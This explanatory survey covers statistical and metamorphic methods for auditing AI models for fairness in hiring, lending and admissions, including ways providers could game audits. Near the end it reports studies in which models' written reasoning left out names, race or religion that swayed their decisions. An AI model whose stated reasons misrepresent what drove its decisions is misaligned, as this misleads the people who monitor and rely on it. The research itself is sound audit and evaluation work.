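The example is admittedly contrived, and on average the fault-seeking tester leaves a slightly better program. But the example shows why a long list of problems found and fixed is poor evidence that few remain. Neither approach is enough for extremely low failure rates. Fault-seeking tests might achieve such a rate but can't demonstrate it, and demonstrating it with operational tests would take too many to run.

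### Sample sizes for a gap between groups

A claim that a model treats two groups equally needs a different calculation, because some people in both groups will receive refusals even if the model is fair. The tester has to estimate two selection rates and subtract them. With $n$ unrelated applications from each group and selection rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is

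$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. A margin of 2 percentage points requires $n = 0.5 \times (1.96/0.02)^2 \approx 4{,}800$ applications per group. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple that number to about 19,200.

Many audits are much smaller. With 100 applications per group, the margin is about 14 points, so an audit could find "no significant difference" even if the model approves men 10 points more often than women. Even with 4,800 per group, an audit would miss a true gap of 2 points about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold for significance. Detecting such a gap 80% of the time takes about 9,800 per group. Certifying that the gap is *below* 2 points requires the whole range of uncertainty to lie within that limit, so a measured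 gap of 1 point with a margin of 2 would not be enough.

Comparing two models' harm rates takes more tests than putting a limit on one model's rate. In Kaur's calculations, 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% in a new model takes about 4,670 prompts for each model.

The figure of 4,800 relies on the bell-curve approximation, which is reasonable for samples this large. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a cruder bound that holds for any selection rates. The margin is $\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller group's sample and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. A margin of 2 points with $\delta = 0.05$ requires a sample of about 21,900 per group.

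Selection rates far from 50% need smaller samples for the same margin of error. At a 5% rate, about 900 per group would be enough for a margin of 2 points, but a 2-point gap at that rate (5% versus 3%) is an impact ratio of only 0.6.

Random sampling requires many applications to cover a small group. If speakers of some language make up 2% of applicants, the auditor would need about 240,000 random applications to include 4,800 from that group. Auditors can sample each group separately instead, and paired tests can considerably reduce the number of applications needed when most pairs receive the same decision.

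### Adaptive tests and anytime-valid guarantees

Few auditors work through a fixed list of tests. Most look at early results, follow up on whatever seems weak and stop when they have seen enough, which violates the assumptions behind these sample sizes. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that an auditor who repeats an ordinary significance test after every test case will eventually get a significant result, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

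Their solution treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the standard is 90% accuracy for every sizeable group of users, and the auditor suspects that some group gets only 70%. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, picks a group and tests a random case from it. A wrong answer multiplies the money by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, since errors are three times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 90%. A right answer multiplies it by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$.

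If the group's accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times (0.7/0.9) = 1$, so the auditor breaks even on average. At higher accuracies the auditor loses money on average. This is true whichever group the auditor picks next. By a standard theorem, the money therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so an auditor who gets there can stop and report a failure with 95% confidence. Three wrong answers in a row are enough, because they turn one unit into 27. Four wrong answers and five right ones are also enough, because they turn one unit into about 23. The guarantee is called anytime-valid because it doesn't depend on when the auditor stops.

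Passing a model takes longer than failing one. The auditor has to set a budget, which is the number of tests within which the search should find a failing group if it is going to find one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the budget runs out, no valid procedure can pass a model that deserves it more often than the procedure's permitted error rate, which here is 5%. After that point, the auditor switches to betting that the groups under test meet the standard, and passes the model if those bets succeed.

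Such a pass means that this auditor's search did not find a failing group. Unless the search would eventually have found any such group, the pass does not support the broader claim that none exists. In simulations with a model made worse at some chemistry questions, auditors who followed fixed plans often passed it. These passes were statistically correct because the model had met the terms of the audits, but the authors warn that readers could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness.

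Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. An adaptive auditor that was not given the categories tested the model against a standard of 83% and learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In some of their experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

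Adaptive testing seems a good fit for outside auditors, who usually have small budgets and want to follow their suspicions. But like other tests that look for failures, it doesn't estimate average accuracy. Its statistical guarantee also covers only groups above a chosen size, which was 5% of cases in these experiments.

### When nothing ties untested answers to tested ones

All of these methods treat the tests as a sample of one system's behaviour. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, drop that assumption. They consider a fixed list of people in two groups, with a yes-or-no decision for each person. An auditor checks some of the decisions and certifies the model. The deployed model must agree with the certified one on every decision the auditor checked, but may differ on any other. The paper calculates how much larger the deployed model's demographic parity gap could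 be than the certified model's.

Let $\Delta(h^*)$ be the gap of the certified model $h^*$ and $\Delta(h')$ the gap of the deployed model $h'$. Verma and colleagues prove that, in the worst case,

$$\Delta(h') - \Delta(h^*) \ge \max\left\{\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}.$$

$B$ is the audit budget, meaning the largest number of decisions that the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ is the number of people in the larger group. $N$ is the number of people whose changed decision would widen the gap. It counts those refused in the group with the higher selection rate and those approved in the other group. (If the rates are equal, either group can play either part.)

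For example, if two groups of 1,000 each have half their members approved, the certified gap is zero. $N$ is 1,000, the sum of 500 refusals in one group and 500 approvals in the other. With a budget of 200, the bound is $(1{,}000 - 200)/1{,}000 = 0.8$, so a deployed model could match all 200 audited answers and still have a gap of 80 percentage points. The bound is exact when the groups are the same size, as they are here.

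Even this assumes that the auditor spends the whole budget on decisions that could widen the gap. Such an audit set would contain only refusals from one group and only approvals from the other, so it would misrepresent the certified model. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor who checks equal numbers from each group and must estimate the gap to within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the possible increase in the example rises to 89.5 points.

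For comparison, an ordinary random sample of 100 people per group would give the measured gap a margin of about 14 points. Most of the difference between 14 and roughly 90 points comes from the assumption that one unchanged system produced both the tested and the untested answers. If an auditor has no grounds for that assumption, the certificate covers little more than the 200 answers.

Real models stay below the worst case because their answers aren't independent. A trained model applies the same parameters to everyone, so changing its decision for one person tends to change its decisions for similar people, including some the auditor checked. Verma and colleagues measured the largest gaps they could find with logistic regression and small neural networks, using data on students, credit applicants and criminal defendants. The increases were consistently smaller than the bound. For logistic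 regression on the defendants' records, very little increase was possible with a budget of more than about 50 checks.

It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to commercial language models. They are far more flexible than the models in the experiments, and the services around them may include filters and rules that don't share the model's parameters.

### Prior knowledge and unrecognisable questions

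Auditors can use prior knowledge to look for signs that a provider answers them differently from its customers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has a private set of cases with known correct answers, and checks whether the model's answers are fair and about as accurate as a competent model's should be. Answers that look fair but are oddly inaccurate give reason to doubt that customers receive the same ones. The cases have to stay private, because the paper proves that knowledge the provider also has gives no such protection.

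The benefit depends on how predictable the task is. Experiments with celebrity photographs and US census records measured how much unfairness could escape this check as the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases. The amount fell to zero in one of the four plotted settings, judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Competent models give nearly the same answers on that task, so unusual errors stand out. In the other three, some unfairness remained undetectable even in the largest audits. Loan decisions are probably closer to those three, since competent lenders often disagree and there may be no correct answer to compare with.

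Another reply is to prevent the provider from recognising the audit questions. In Godinot and colleagues' proposed protocol, the auditor and provider agree on a large set of cases, and the provider commits to an answer for every one. The auditor then reads a random subset of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides the auditor's selection from the provider. The fairness result then has to hold for a random sample of the whole set. The auditor also includes some cases whose true answers it knows from another source.

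Godinot and colleagues calculated how often an auditor would notice that the provider's answers understated the gap by half. With 50 known cases, the chance of noticing rose from 68% in a conventional audit to 90% for racial gaps in the defendants' records, and from 20% to 36% for gender gaps in credit card data. It rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% for a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller language group made up about 8% of cases.

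The certificate also covers only the agreed set, so that set has to resemble real use. The protocol needs the provider's cooperation, which a regulator may be able to compel but a journalist or academic usually cannot. Godinot and colleagues suggest that the known answers could come from the provider's public service. Journalists and academics can do this part themselves, since anyone with an ordinary customer account can collect those answers and compare them with what the provider submits to an official audit.

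## Experiments with systematically generated prompts

The sample sizes in the last section run into the thousands, so experimenters need programs to write the prompts and judge the answers. Many use metamorphic testing, which lets them compare a model's answers to related prompts without knowing the correct answer to either.

### Relations in place of right answers

Each metamorphic test has a source prompt and a follow-up prompt, which the tester makes by changing the source in a specified way. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the intended function. Any correct system must satisfy it, so a violation reveals a fault.

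Let $f(x)$ be the bank's decision on application $x$, and let $x'$ be a changed version. If only the name changes, the expected relation is $f(x') = f(x)$. If the only change is a higher income, the expected relation is weaker, in that an approval should not become a refusal. CheckList, an influential tool from 2020, used both relations, calling them "invariance" and "directional expectation". It arranged its tests in a grid, with linguistic abilities on one axis and types of test on the other, and according to Zheng and colleagues it exposed basic failures in commercial language-processing systems.

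CheckList fills slots in sentence templates. ASTRAEA, a tool for fairness testing, generates sentences from a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining words. A hypothetical grammar with just 20 kinds of person, 10 verbs and 10 objects would yield 2,000 sentences. Swapping the person in a sentence produces a follow-up prompt. However, the generated sentences all sound alike.

Developers of later tools have had many more relations to choose from. *LLMORPH* (2026) implements 36 of the 191 relations its developers collected, and Zheng and colleagues report that the tool has run more than half a million groups of related prompts.

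### GenFair step by step

In *GenFair*, Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) applied equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis to GPT-4.0 and LLaMA-3.0. Their method starts with sentence templates with slots for personal attributes. Equivalence partitioning divides each attribute into classes, and members of those classes fill the slots. Mutation operators, which are rules for altering a sentence, then vary the wording. A boundary step swaps one extreme of an attribute for the other, such as "old" for "young".

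These steps produce the source prompts, and Srinivasan and Abdel ran 7,000 of them. Eight metamorphic relations turn source prompts into follow-ups. The model answers both prompts, a program labels the tone of each answer, and the test counts as a fault if the labels differ. The approach builds on *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used relations based on tone.

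Srinivasan and Abdel compared the fault detection rate (the share of tests that found a fault) with the rates for template-based tests and ASTRAEA.

| Source of the tests | GPT-4.0 | LLaMA-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Templates | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| ASTRAEA | 0.39 | 0.36 |

### What a rate of 0.73 measures

In the top row, 73% is the share of tests in which GPT-4.0's two answers received different tone labels. This is not necessarily the share of tests in which the model was unfair, because two answers to the *same* prompt can also receive different labels.

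Suppose an answer to some source prompt comes out warm with probability 0.6, neutral with probability 0.3 and cold with probability 0.1. If the tester submits that prompt twice, the labels differ with probability $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$. In general, write $q_k$ for the probability of label $k$ on the source prompt and $q'_k$ for its probability on the follow-up. Two answers to the source prompt disagree with probability $W = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2$, and two answers to the follow-up disagree with probability $W' = 1 - \sum_k q_k'^2$. One answer to each disagrees with probability $D = 1 - \sum_k q_k q'_k$. A little algebra gives

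$$D - \frac{W + W'}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (q_k - q'_k)^2.$$

The left-hand side is the disagreement beyond what chance produces. It is zero if the two prompts have the same distribution of tones, and positive otherwise. If the follow-up makes the model somewhat colder, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the paired answers disagree 59% of the time. Chance accounts for 58 of those percentage points, so a real shift of 10 points in tone adds one point to the fault rate.

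A tester can therefore learn very little from $D$ alone. A simple remedy is to submit some prompts twice unchanged and report how often those pairs "fail". Srinivasan and Abdel report no such baseline. With $K$ labels, chance disagreement is at most $1 - 1/K$, which it reaches when the labels are equally likely. It could not exceed 0.67 with three labels, but with four it could reach 0.75, enough to produce GenFair's figure without any bias.

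The temperature setting would roughly indicate how much the answers vary by chance from run to run, but the paper gives it as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. The answers would vary much more at 0.7.

Comparing GenFair with the other two methods doesn't remove the problem, because chance disagreement depends on the prompt, and a method that generates more varied prompts may get more varied answers. GenFair's lead might come from better tests, more chance disagreement, or both.

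Some of its follow-up prompts should also change the tone of the answer. The example for one relation changes "is recognized" to "is not recognized", and a model that answered both prompts in the same tone would be worse than one that didn't. If each of the eight relations supplied an equal share of the tests, an invalid relation could add up to 12.5 percentage points to the fault rate.

The experiment shows that prompts generated this way often produce answers with different tone labels. A buyer or regulator would be wrong to treat how often this happens as a rate of unfairness.

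### Too many combinations

GenFair's attribute table allows 120,000 combinations, of which the 7,000 source prompts could have covered at most 6%. Low coverage is usual when several attributes are partitioned at once, because the numbers of classes multiply. Six attributes with five classes each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, and a seventh would give 78,125.

Pairwise testing is the standard way to reduce the number of tests. It requires only that every pair of classes from two different attributes appear together in some test. For six attributes with five classes each, 25 well-chosen combinations are enough. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment that used this technique to find inconsistencies in GPT-3. In fairness testing, however, a model may be biased against older immigrant women, for example, without showing bias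 for any two of those attributes together. Pairwise tests would detect this bias only if they happened to include all three attributes in the same test.

Testers can also save effort by running the most promising relations first. In *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models*, Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) ranked relations by how much variety they introduced into the sentences. Testing in that order exposed a first failure sooner than testing in random order. This helps testers looking for failures, but it makes the resulting failure rate even less representative.

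GenFair's classes also come from a list of attributes, with no evidence that a model treats the members of a class the same way. The age class "old" might contain both "elderly" and "retired", and a model could respond to the two words quite differently.

### Boundaries that are edges

Swapping "old" for "young" is a reasonable fairness test, but it can't locate where the model's behaviour changes, because both inputs are far from the boundary between their partitions.

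Strict boundary tests are possible with language models when the system has written rules. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents in simulated businesses. One banking rule lets the agent change an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. A customer who gives a date of birth and a phone number meets this requirement, while one who gives only a date of birth falls one detail short. The tester sends a request from one side of this boundary and checks that the agent follows the rule.

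The tester can't see the agent's rules, so *AdaT²* works them out from the agent's replies, for example when the agent explains a refusal. It then writes tests and variations on them, such as leaving out one required detail. Across four businesses, between 62.7% and 83.3% of its tests were valid boundary tests whose expected behaviour followed from the agent's actual instructions, code or knowledge base. For an earlier method, AgentEval, the range was 47.7% to 68.1%.

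Lin and colleagues also planted eight faults in each of two agents. Their tests detected all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent, while AgentEval's detected five and two. AgentEval had fewer than a third as many tests, which may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues' method assumes that the agent follows its policy in most conversations. If an agent always broke some rule, the tester would learn the wrong rule from its replies.

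Fairness tests seldom have such edges, but some attributes are numeric, and a tester could vary them across their full range, as in the earlier example of a loan letter submitted at every age. Recent lending experiments have used coarser designs. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave each mortgage application two values for the minority share of the neighbourhood's population. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) described applicants as "young" or "old" and kept their income at $50,000. With only two values, a tester can detect a difference but can't tell whether it builds up gradually or appears at a particular point, which a lender trying to correct the model would want to know.

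### Who judges the answers

The simplest automatic judge checks whether two answers are identical. *Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) tried this rule, taken from an earlier framework called METAL, on open-ended answers. The rule classed every pair as biased because no two answers matched word for word.

They used a language model as the judge instead, after comparing nine candidates with human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 470 tests by hand and found bias in 35.3%. On the seven relations that compare two open-ended answers, the candidates made very different errors. Llama 3.1 8B caught every biased pair, but 56% of its flags were wrong. Only 21% of the flags from OpenAI's o3-mini were wrong, but it missed 63% of the biased pairs. These figures imply that Llama flagged nearly five times as many pairs as o3-mini on the same answers, so the choice of judge could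 determine whether an audit reports a serious problem or a modest one.

On average, the judges caught 83% of biased cases when they saw the source and follow-up answers together, and 40% when they saw only the follow-up. Seeing both answers also led to more false alarms, with the share of flags that were correct falling from 74% to 58%.

Romero-Arjona and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, as the judge for their main experiment. They ran 3,350 tests, built from 14 relations, on each of 11 models, or 36,850 test runs in total. The tests covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Overall, 29% of the runs were classed as biased, with rates ranging from 21% for o3-mini to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

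The type of test mattered far more than the model. When a model had to complete a sentence, 85% of runs counted as biased, compared with only 3% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. This is partly because two scores had to differ by at least three points to count as biased. A model that always gave landlords a 4 for reliability and homeless people a 2 would pass.

The researchers then reviewed 670 of the flagged runs and reported that 92% of the flags were correct. That figure excludes runs with a faulty prompt or an unusable answer, which made up about 13% of the sample. Over the whole sample, both reviewers independently agreed with the judge in 79.6% of cases. They knew that every run had been flagged, which may have made them more likely to see bias. Because they reviewed only flagged runs, they also couldn't tell how many biased answers the judge missed.

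A judge's reliability also depends on how common bias is. Suppose a judge catches 70% of biased pairs and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones. If 35% of pairs are biased, it flags 31% of all pairs, and about a fifth of those flags are wrong. If only 5% are biased, it flags 13% of all pairs, and nearly three quarters of those flags are wrong. A judge that did well on the answers of a small, often biased model may therefore be a poor choice for testing a less biased one.

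Answers to narrower questions are easier to judge. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Who do you think are lazier, men or women?" The judge, GPT-4o-mini, only had to decide whether the answer to such a question picked one group. Across all question types, it made 14 errors in a hand-checked sample of 420. *Meta-Fair* similarly found that verdicts on scores and yes-or-no answers were much more stable than verdicts on free text. But yes-or-no questions will not reveal bias in the wording of longer text, such as a letter.

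Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, score how similar two answers are in meaning and require the tester to state a pass mark in advance. They report detecting up to 60% more fairness violations than an existing metamorphic method. Stating the pass mark is an improvement because it lets readers see what counted as fair. But a higher pass mark flags more pairs, so extra detections are a gain only if they are correct. Similarity scores can also miss opposite decisions, because "We can approve your loan" and "We cannot approve your loan" are nearly the same sentence.

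### Whether the relation is justified

Even with a perfect judge, a bad relation would make a test unreliable. Zheng and colleagues write that a relation that is too weak misses important failures, while one that is too strong raises false alarms. They add that relations written by language models can sound plausible and still be invalid.

In *Meta-Fair*, for example, adding "from a Taoist perspective" to a request for tips on personal development changes what the user is asking for, so the answer should change too. When the tests used names to signal religion, some models took "Krishna" and "Moses" to be the religious figures. The reviewers discarded cases like these.

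Other cases are harder to settle. One test asks a model to complete a sentence about a child's aspirations, and then one about the aspirations of a child from a poor family. A different answer might reflect a stereotype or the fact that poverty limits what people can plan for. The judge's instructions rule out the second explanation, because they treat any change in content, tone or usefulness as possible evidence of bias. The reviewers also counted significant changes in content that the attribute had influenced. Their agreement with the judge shows that both applied the same definition of bias, but someone who rejects that definition has no reason to accept the 85% figure.

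Salimian and colleagues avoid some of this by asking questions that a model should decline to answer however they are worded. They took 385 questions from the existing BiasAsker set and reworded each in six ways. They put every version to six models three times and used the majority verdict. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, first checked that each rewording still asked the same thing. In a sample of 534 rewordings, it rejected 41, including one that changed "support Hitler" to "don't condemn Hitler".

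The results varied widely by type of rewording. Putting a related sentence in front of the question cut the share of unbiased answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 61.3% to 33.8%. Naming the two groups in the opposite order made no significant difference for any model. Of the 36 comparisons between a rewording and the original questions, 14 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about two. Rewording reduced biased answers in only one of the 14, where GPT-4o-mini received questions that began with an appeal to academic curiosity.

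This is better evidence than a single run of each prompt, and it supports the conclusion that a model which declines a prejudiced question may answer it when the wording changes. It doesn't measure how the same models would treat two loan applicants. Some of the added sentences were also not neutral. In one version, the question of whether young or old people were more stupid followed a statement that today's teenagers are exposed to more media each day than any earlier generation.

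A relation can also fail for reasons outside the language model. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that retrieve passages from a database and give them to a model along with the user's text. The task was to classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers added 21 demographic cues, such as a person's race or age, which should not affect the answer. With three small models, these cues broke up to a third of the relations, and racial cues were the main cause.

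Here the cue can change both the prompt the model reads and the passages the system retrieves. Oliveira and colleagues could examine the retrieved passages, so they built a separate score for retrieval. It is the average distance in meaning between the passages retrieved with and without the cue, plus the share of passages whose label, toxic or not, changed. A customer of a closed service sees only the final answer, so they could not tell whether bias came from the model or the search. The database in this experiment consisted of online comments, some of them abusive, so a bank that retrieved its own lending rules might get a very different result.

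### A sounder test of tone

A tester who suspects that the bank's model writes colder refusals to older applicants first needs a comparison in which age should make no difference. Age can matter for a long loan, as in the earlier sweep, but applicants of 40 and 55 would both finish repaying a five-year loan well before the bank's upper limit of 65. The tester can therefore write letters that request a five-year loan and differ only in the applicant's age, and can justify expecting the same tone in any refusals.

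The tester must next separate the effect of age from chance variation. Zheng and colleagues note that many studies run each prompt only once or a few times, and they call for repeated runs and comparisons of whole distributions of outputs. *Meta-Fair* ran 134 of its tests ten times on each model and found that some verdicts changed from run to run, especially for open-ended questions and small models. Those repeats measured how stable the verdicts were, but not how often the judge would flag two answers to an identical prompt, which is the baseline the tester needs.

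With about 190 replies to each version of one letter, a tester could estimate the difference in the share of cold replies to within 10 percentage points, but only for that letter. A tester who wants to know about refusals in general would do better to write 190 different letters and submit both versions of each, perhaps two or three times. The repeats then provide the baseline, and the average difference across letters is the result.

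The judge should see one reply at a time, without the applicant's age, so that it can't apply its own expectations about older people. *Meta-Fair* told the models not to mention demographic attributes and to answer in lists of at most 100 words. These instructions make judging easier but change the behaviour being tested, since the bank's customers receive ordinary letters. Deleting ages from the finished replies doesn't affect the model's behaviour, although a mention of a pension would still reveal that the applicant is older.

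Such hints matter because a judge's errors can differ between groups. If the judge mislabels as cold 5% of warm replies to applicants aged 40 and 10% of those to applicants aged 55, a model that writes only warm replies will appear to have a five-point bias against older people. *SANE* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to judges, and the tester could similarly add a mention of a pension to a warm reply and check that the label stays the same. People should also label a random sample of replies to both age groups, including replies that the judge called warm.

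## Paired-application experiments in hiring, lending and admissions

Yes-or-no decisions on two versions of an application are easier to compare than the tone of two letters, because no second model has to judge the answers. The design comes from social scientists, who have long sent employers fictitious résumés that differ in the applicant's name. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points and adapts the method to 14 language models.

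Experiments on people usually compare averages across many employers, because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. With a language model that has no memory of earlier requests, a tester can submit the two versions separately, and the first won't affect the response to the second. The tester can therefore directly compare the responses to the same application, with the name as the only planned difference between the inputs.

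### What 1,000 pairs can show

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 letters to the bank's model, each once under a woman's name and once under a man's. In 910 pairs, the model makes the same decision on both versions. In 60 pairs it approves only the woman's version, and in 30 only the man's. The gap in approval rates is $(60-30)/1{,}000$, or 3 percentage points, whatever the model decided in the other 910 pairs.

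McNemar's test checks whether chance could plausibly produce such an imbalance among the 90 discordant pairs. If the name made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b = 60$ and $c = 30$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{30^2}{90} = 10.$$

Ninety tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 2 times in 1,000 ($p \approx 0.002$). Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. The test statistic is then 9.3, and $p$ is still about 0.002.

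Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. The 95% margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 1.9 points. With 1,000 unrelated applications from each group and approval rates near 50%, the margin would be 4.4 points, so a 3-point gap would not be significant. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 5,600 unrelated applications per group.

Random variation is also less of a problem here than it was for GenFair's fault rate, which counted every disagreement as a fault. If the model sometimes gives different decisions on identical letters, the extra discordant pairs fall about equally on both sides, which leaves the expected gap unchanged but makes it harder to detect. Adding 200 such pairs to each side would give counts of 260 and 230. The gap would still be 3 points, but the statistic would fall to 1.8 and $p$ would rise to about 0.18.

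McNemar's test detects only a net preference, so opposite shifts in different kinds of applications can cancel out. A tester who suspects this has to decide beforehand how to group the applications, then test each group separately.

Gao and colleagues tested each model on 24,024 pairs of Black and White names, using real advertisements for entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. This 2.1-percentage-point gap was larger than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and Walters measured among 108 large American employers. The 13 models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The paper describes a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the models tested dates from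 before 2024.

Results from hiring may not carry over to lending. In an experiment by Bowen, Price and colleagues that altered the applicant's race in real loan data, large language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones. Public Citizen reproduces the abstract in *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*.

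### Gaps that appear in more realistic prompts

A model's results can also change within one task when the tester adds ordinary details to the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a setting where earlier researchers had found little bias. They gave models a résumé with a name and pronouns, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Four open models had racial gaps of about 2 points or less.

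The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, but kept the same warning against discrimination. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

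Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Across all the experiments, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap that the added details produced favoured Black or female candidates.

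The careers page praised diversity, which could have caused the gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages and found gaps of similar size. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used text from Palantir's careers page and a job in Texas.

This may be partly because the added details made the models more selective. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% to 83% in the realistic one. If a model in effect scores each candidate out of 100 and adds 2 points for a certain kind of name, the name changes the decision only for candidates who would otherwise miss the pass mark by 2 points or less. If 1% of candidates are that close to a lenient mark and 8% are that close to a strict one, the same bonus produces a gap in acceptance rates of 1 percentage point in the first case and 8 in the second.

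Including many borderline applications, like testing boundary values in software, helps a tester find out whether a name matters at all, because a name is unlikely to change the decision on an outstanding or hopeless candidate. But the gap between names among borderline candidates will overstate the gap in the whole pool.

These prompts still did not closely resemble real recruitment. They typically lacked a detailed job description, for example, and nobody knows which further details would widen or close the gap. An auditor who can't see an employer's instructions to the model could easily test a prompt that produces a different result from the employer's prompt.

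### Reasons missing from the written reasoning

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, may not reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of commercial models for relevant words in conditions with significant gaps, and had GPT-4o review it as well. They found no justification that mentioned race or gender.

They then examined a scenario in which Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The model reached different decisions on two versions of the same résumé in 63 cases, and its reasoning never acknowledged a demographic factor. One of these résumés described an IT specialist with about 20 years of mostly military experience. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview, but when the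 name was Todd Baker, it rejected the candidate, citing the military background and lack of modern technology experience.

This one pair proves little, because a model that samples its answers might give opposite arguments about the same candidate under the same name. The evidence that names mattered comes from the gap across many pairs. If names did influence decisions and the reasoning never mentioned them, an auditor can't treat unobjectionable reasoning as evidence of fair treatment. The omission also doesn't show that the model deliberately hid anything, because the reasoning is itself an output and may leave out factors that affected the answer.

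### Searching for attributes nobody listed

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test for the influence of race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attributes, so testers can find influences they hadn't thought to look for. The method searches for attributes that shift a model's decisions but rarely appear among its stated reasons. It needs only black-box access to a model that writes out its reasoning.

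The method first groups the applications by similarity and picks 30 representative ones. A language model reads these and proposes attributes that might sway a biased person. It isn't given the tested model's answers, so it can't choose attributes to fit chance patterns in them. Another model then rewrites each application in two versions, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A third model checks whether the rewriting changed anything else, which eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes.

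Arcuschin and colleagues have the tested model decide on both versions of each application, starting with about 200 applications and adding more in stages. They apply McNemar's test at each stage. They drop an attribute if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the responses from discordant pairs, in which the two versions received different decisions.

Testing many attributes risks false discoveries. If 100 irrelevant attributes each had a 5% chance of appearing significant, about five would. The researchers use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, each needs $p < 0.0005$, so the bank example with 60 and 30 discordant pairs would no longer count as a finding. They also set stricter thresholds at the early stages to compensate for checking the results more than once.

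They tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, with 1,336 to 2,500 applications per task. These are some of the effects they found:

| Task | Model | Version the model favoured | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Fluent English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 |
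| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female | 6.0 |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Minority-sounding name | 5.8 |

In the religion test, the two versions of a loan application differed by one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

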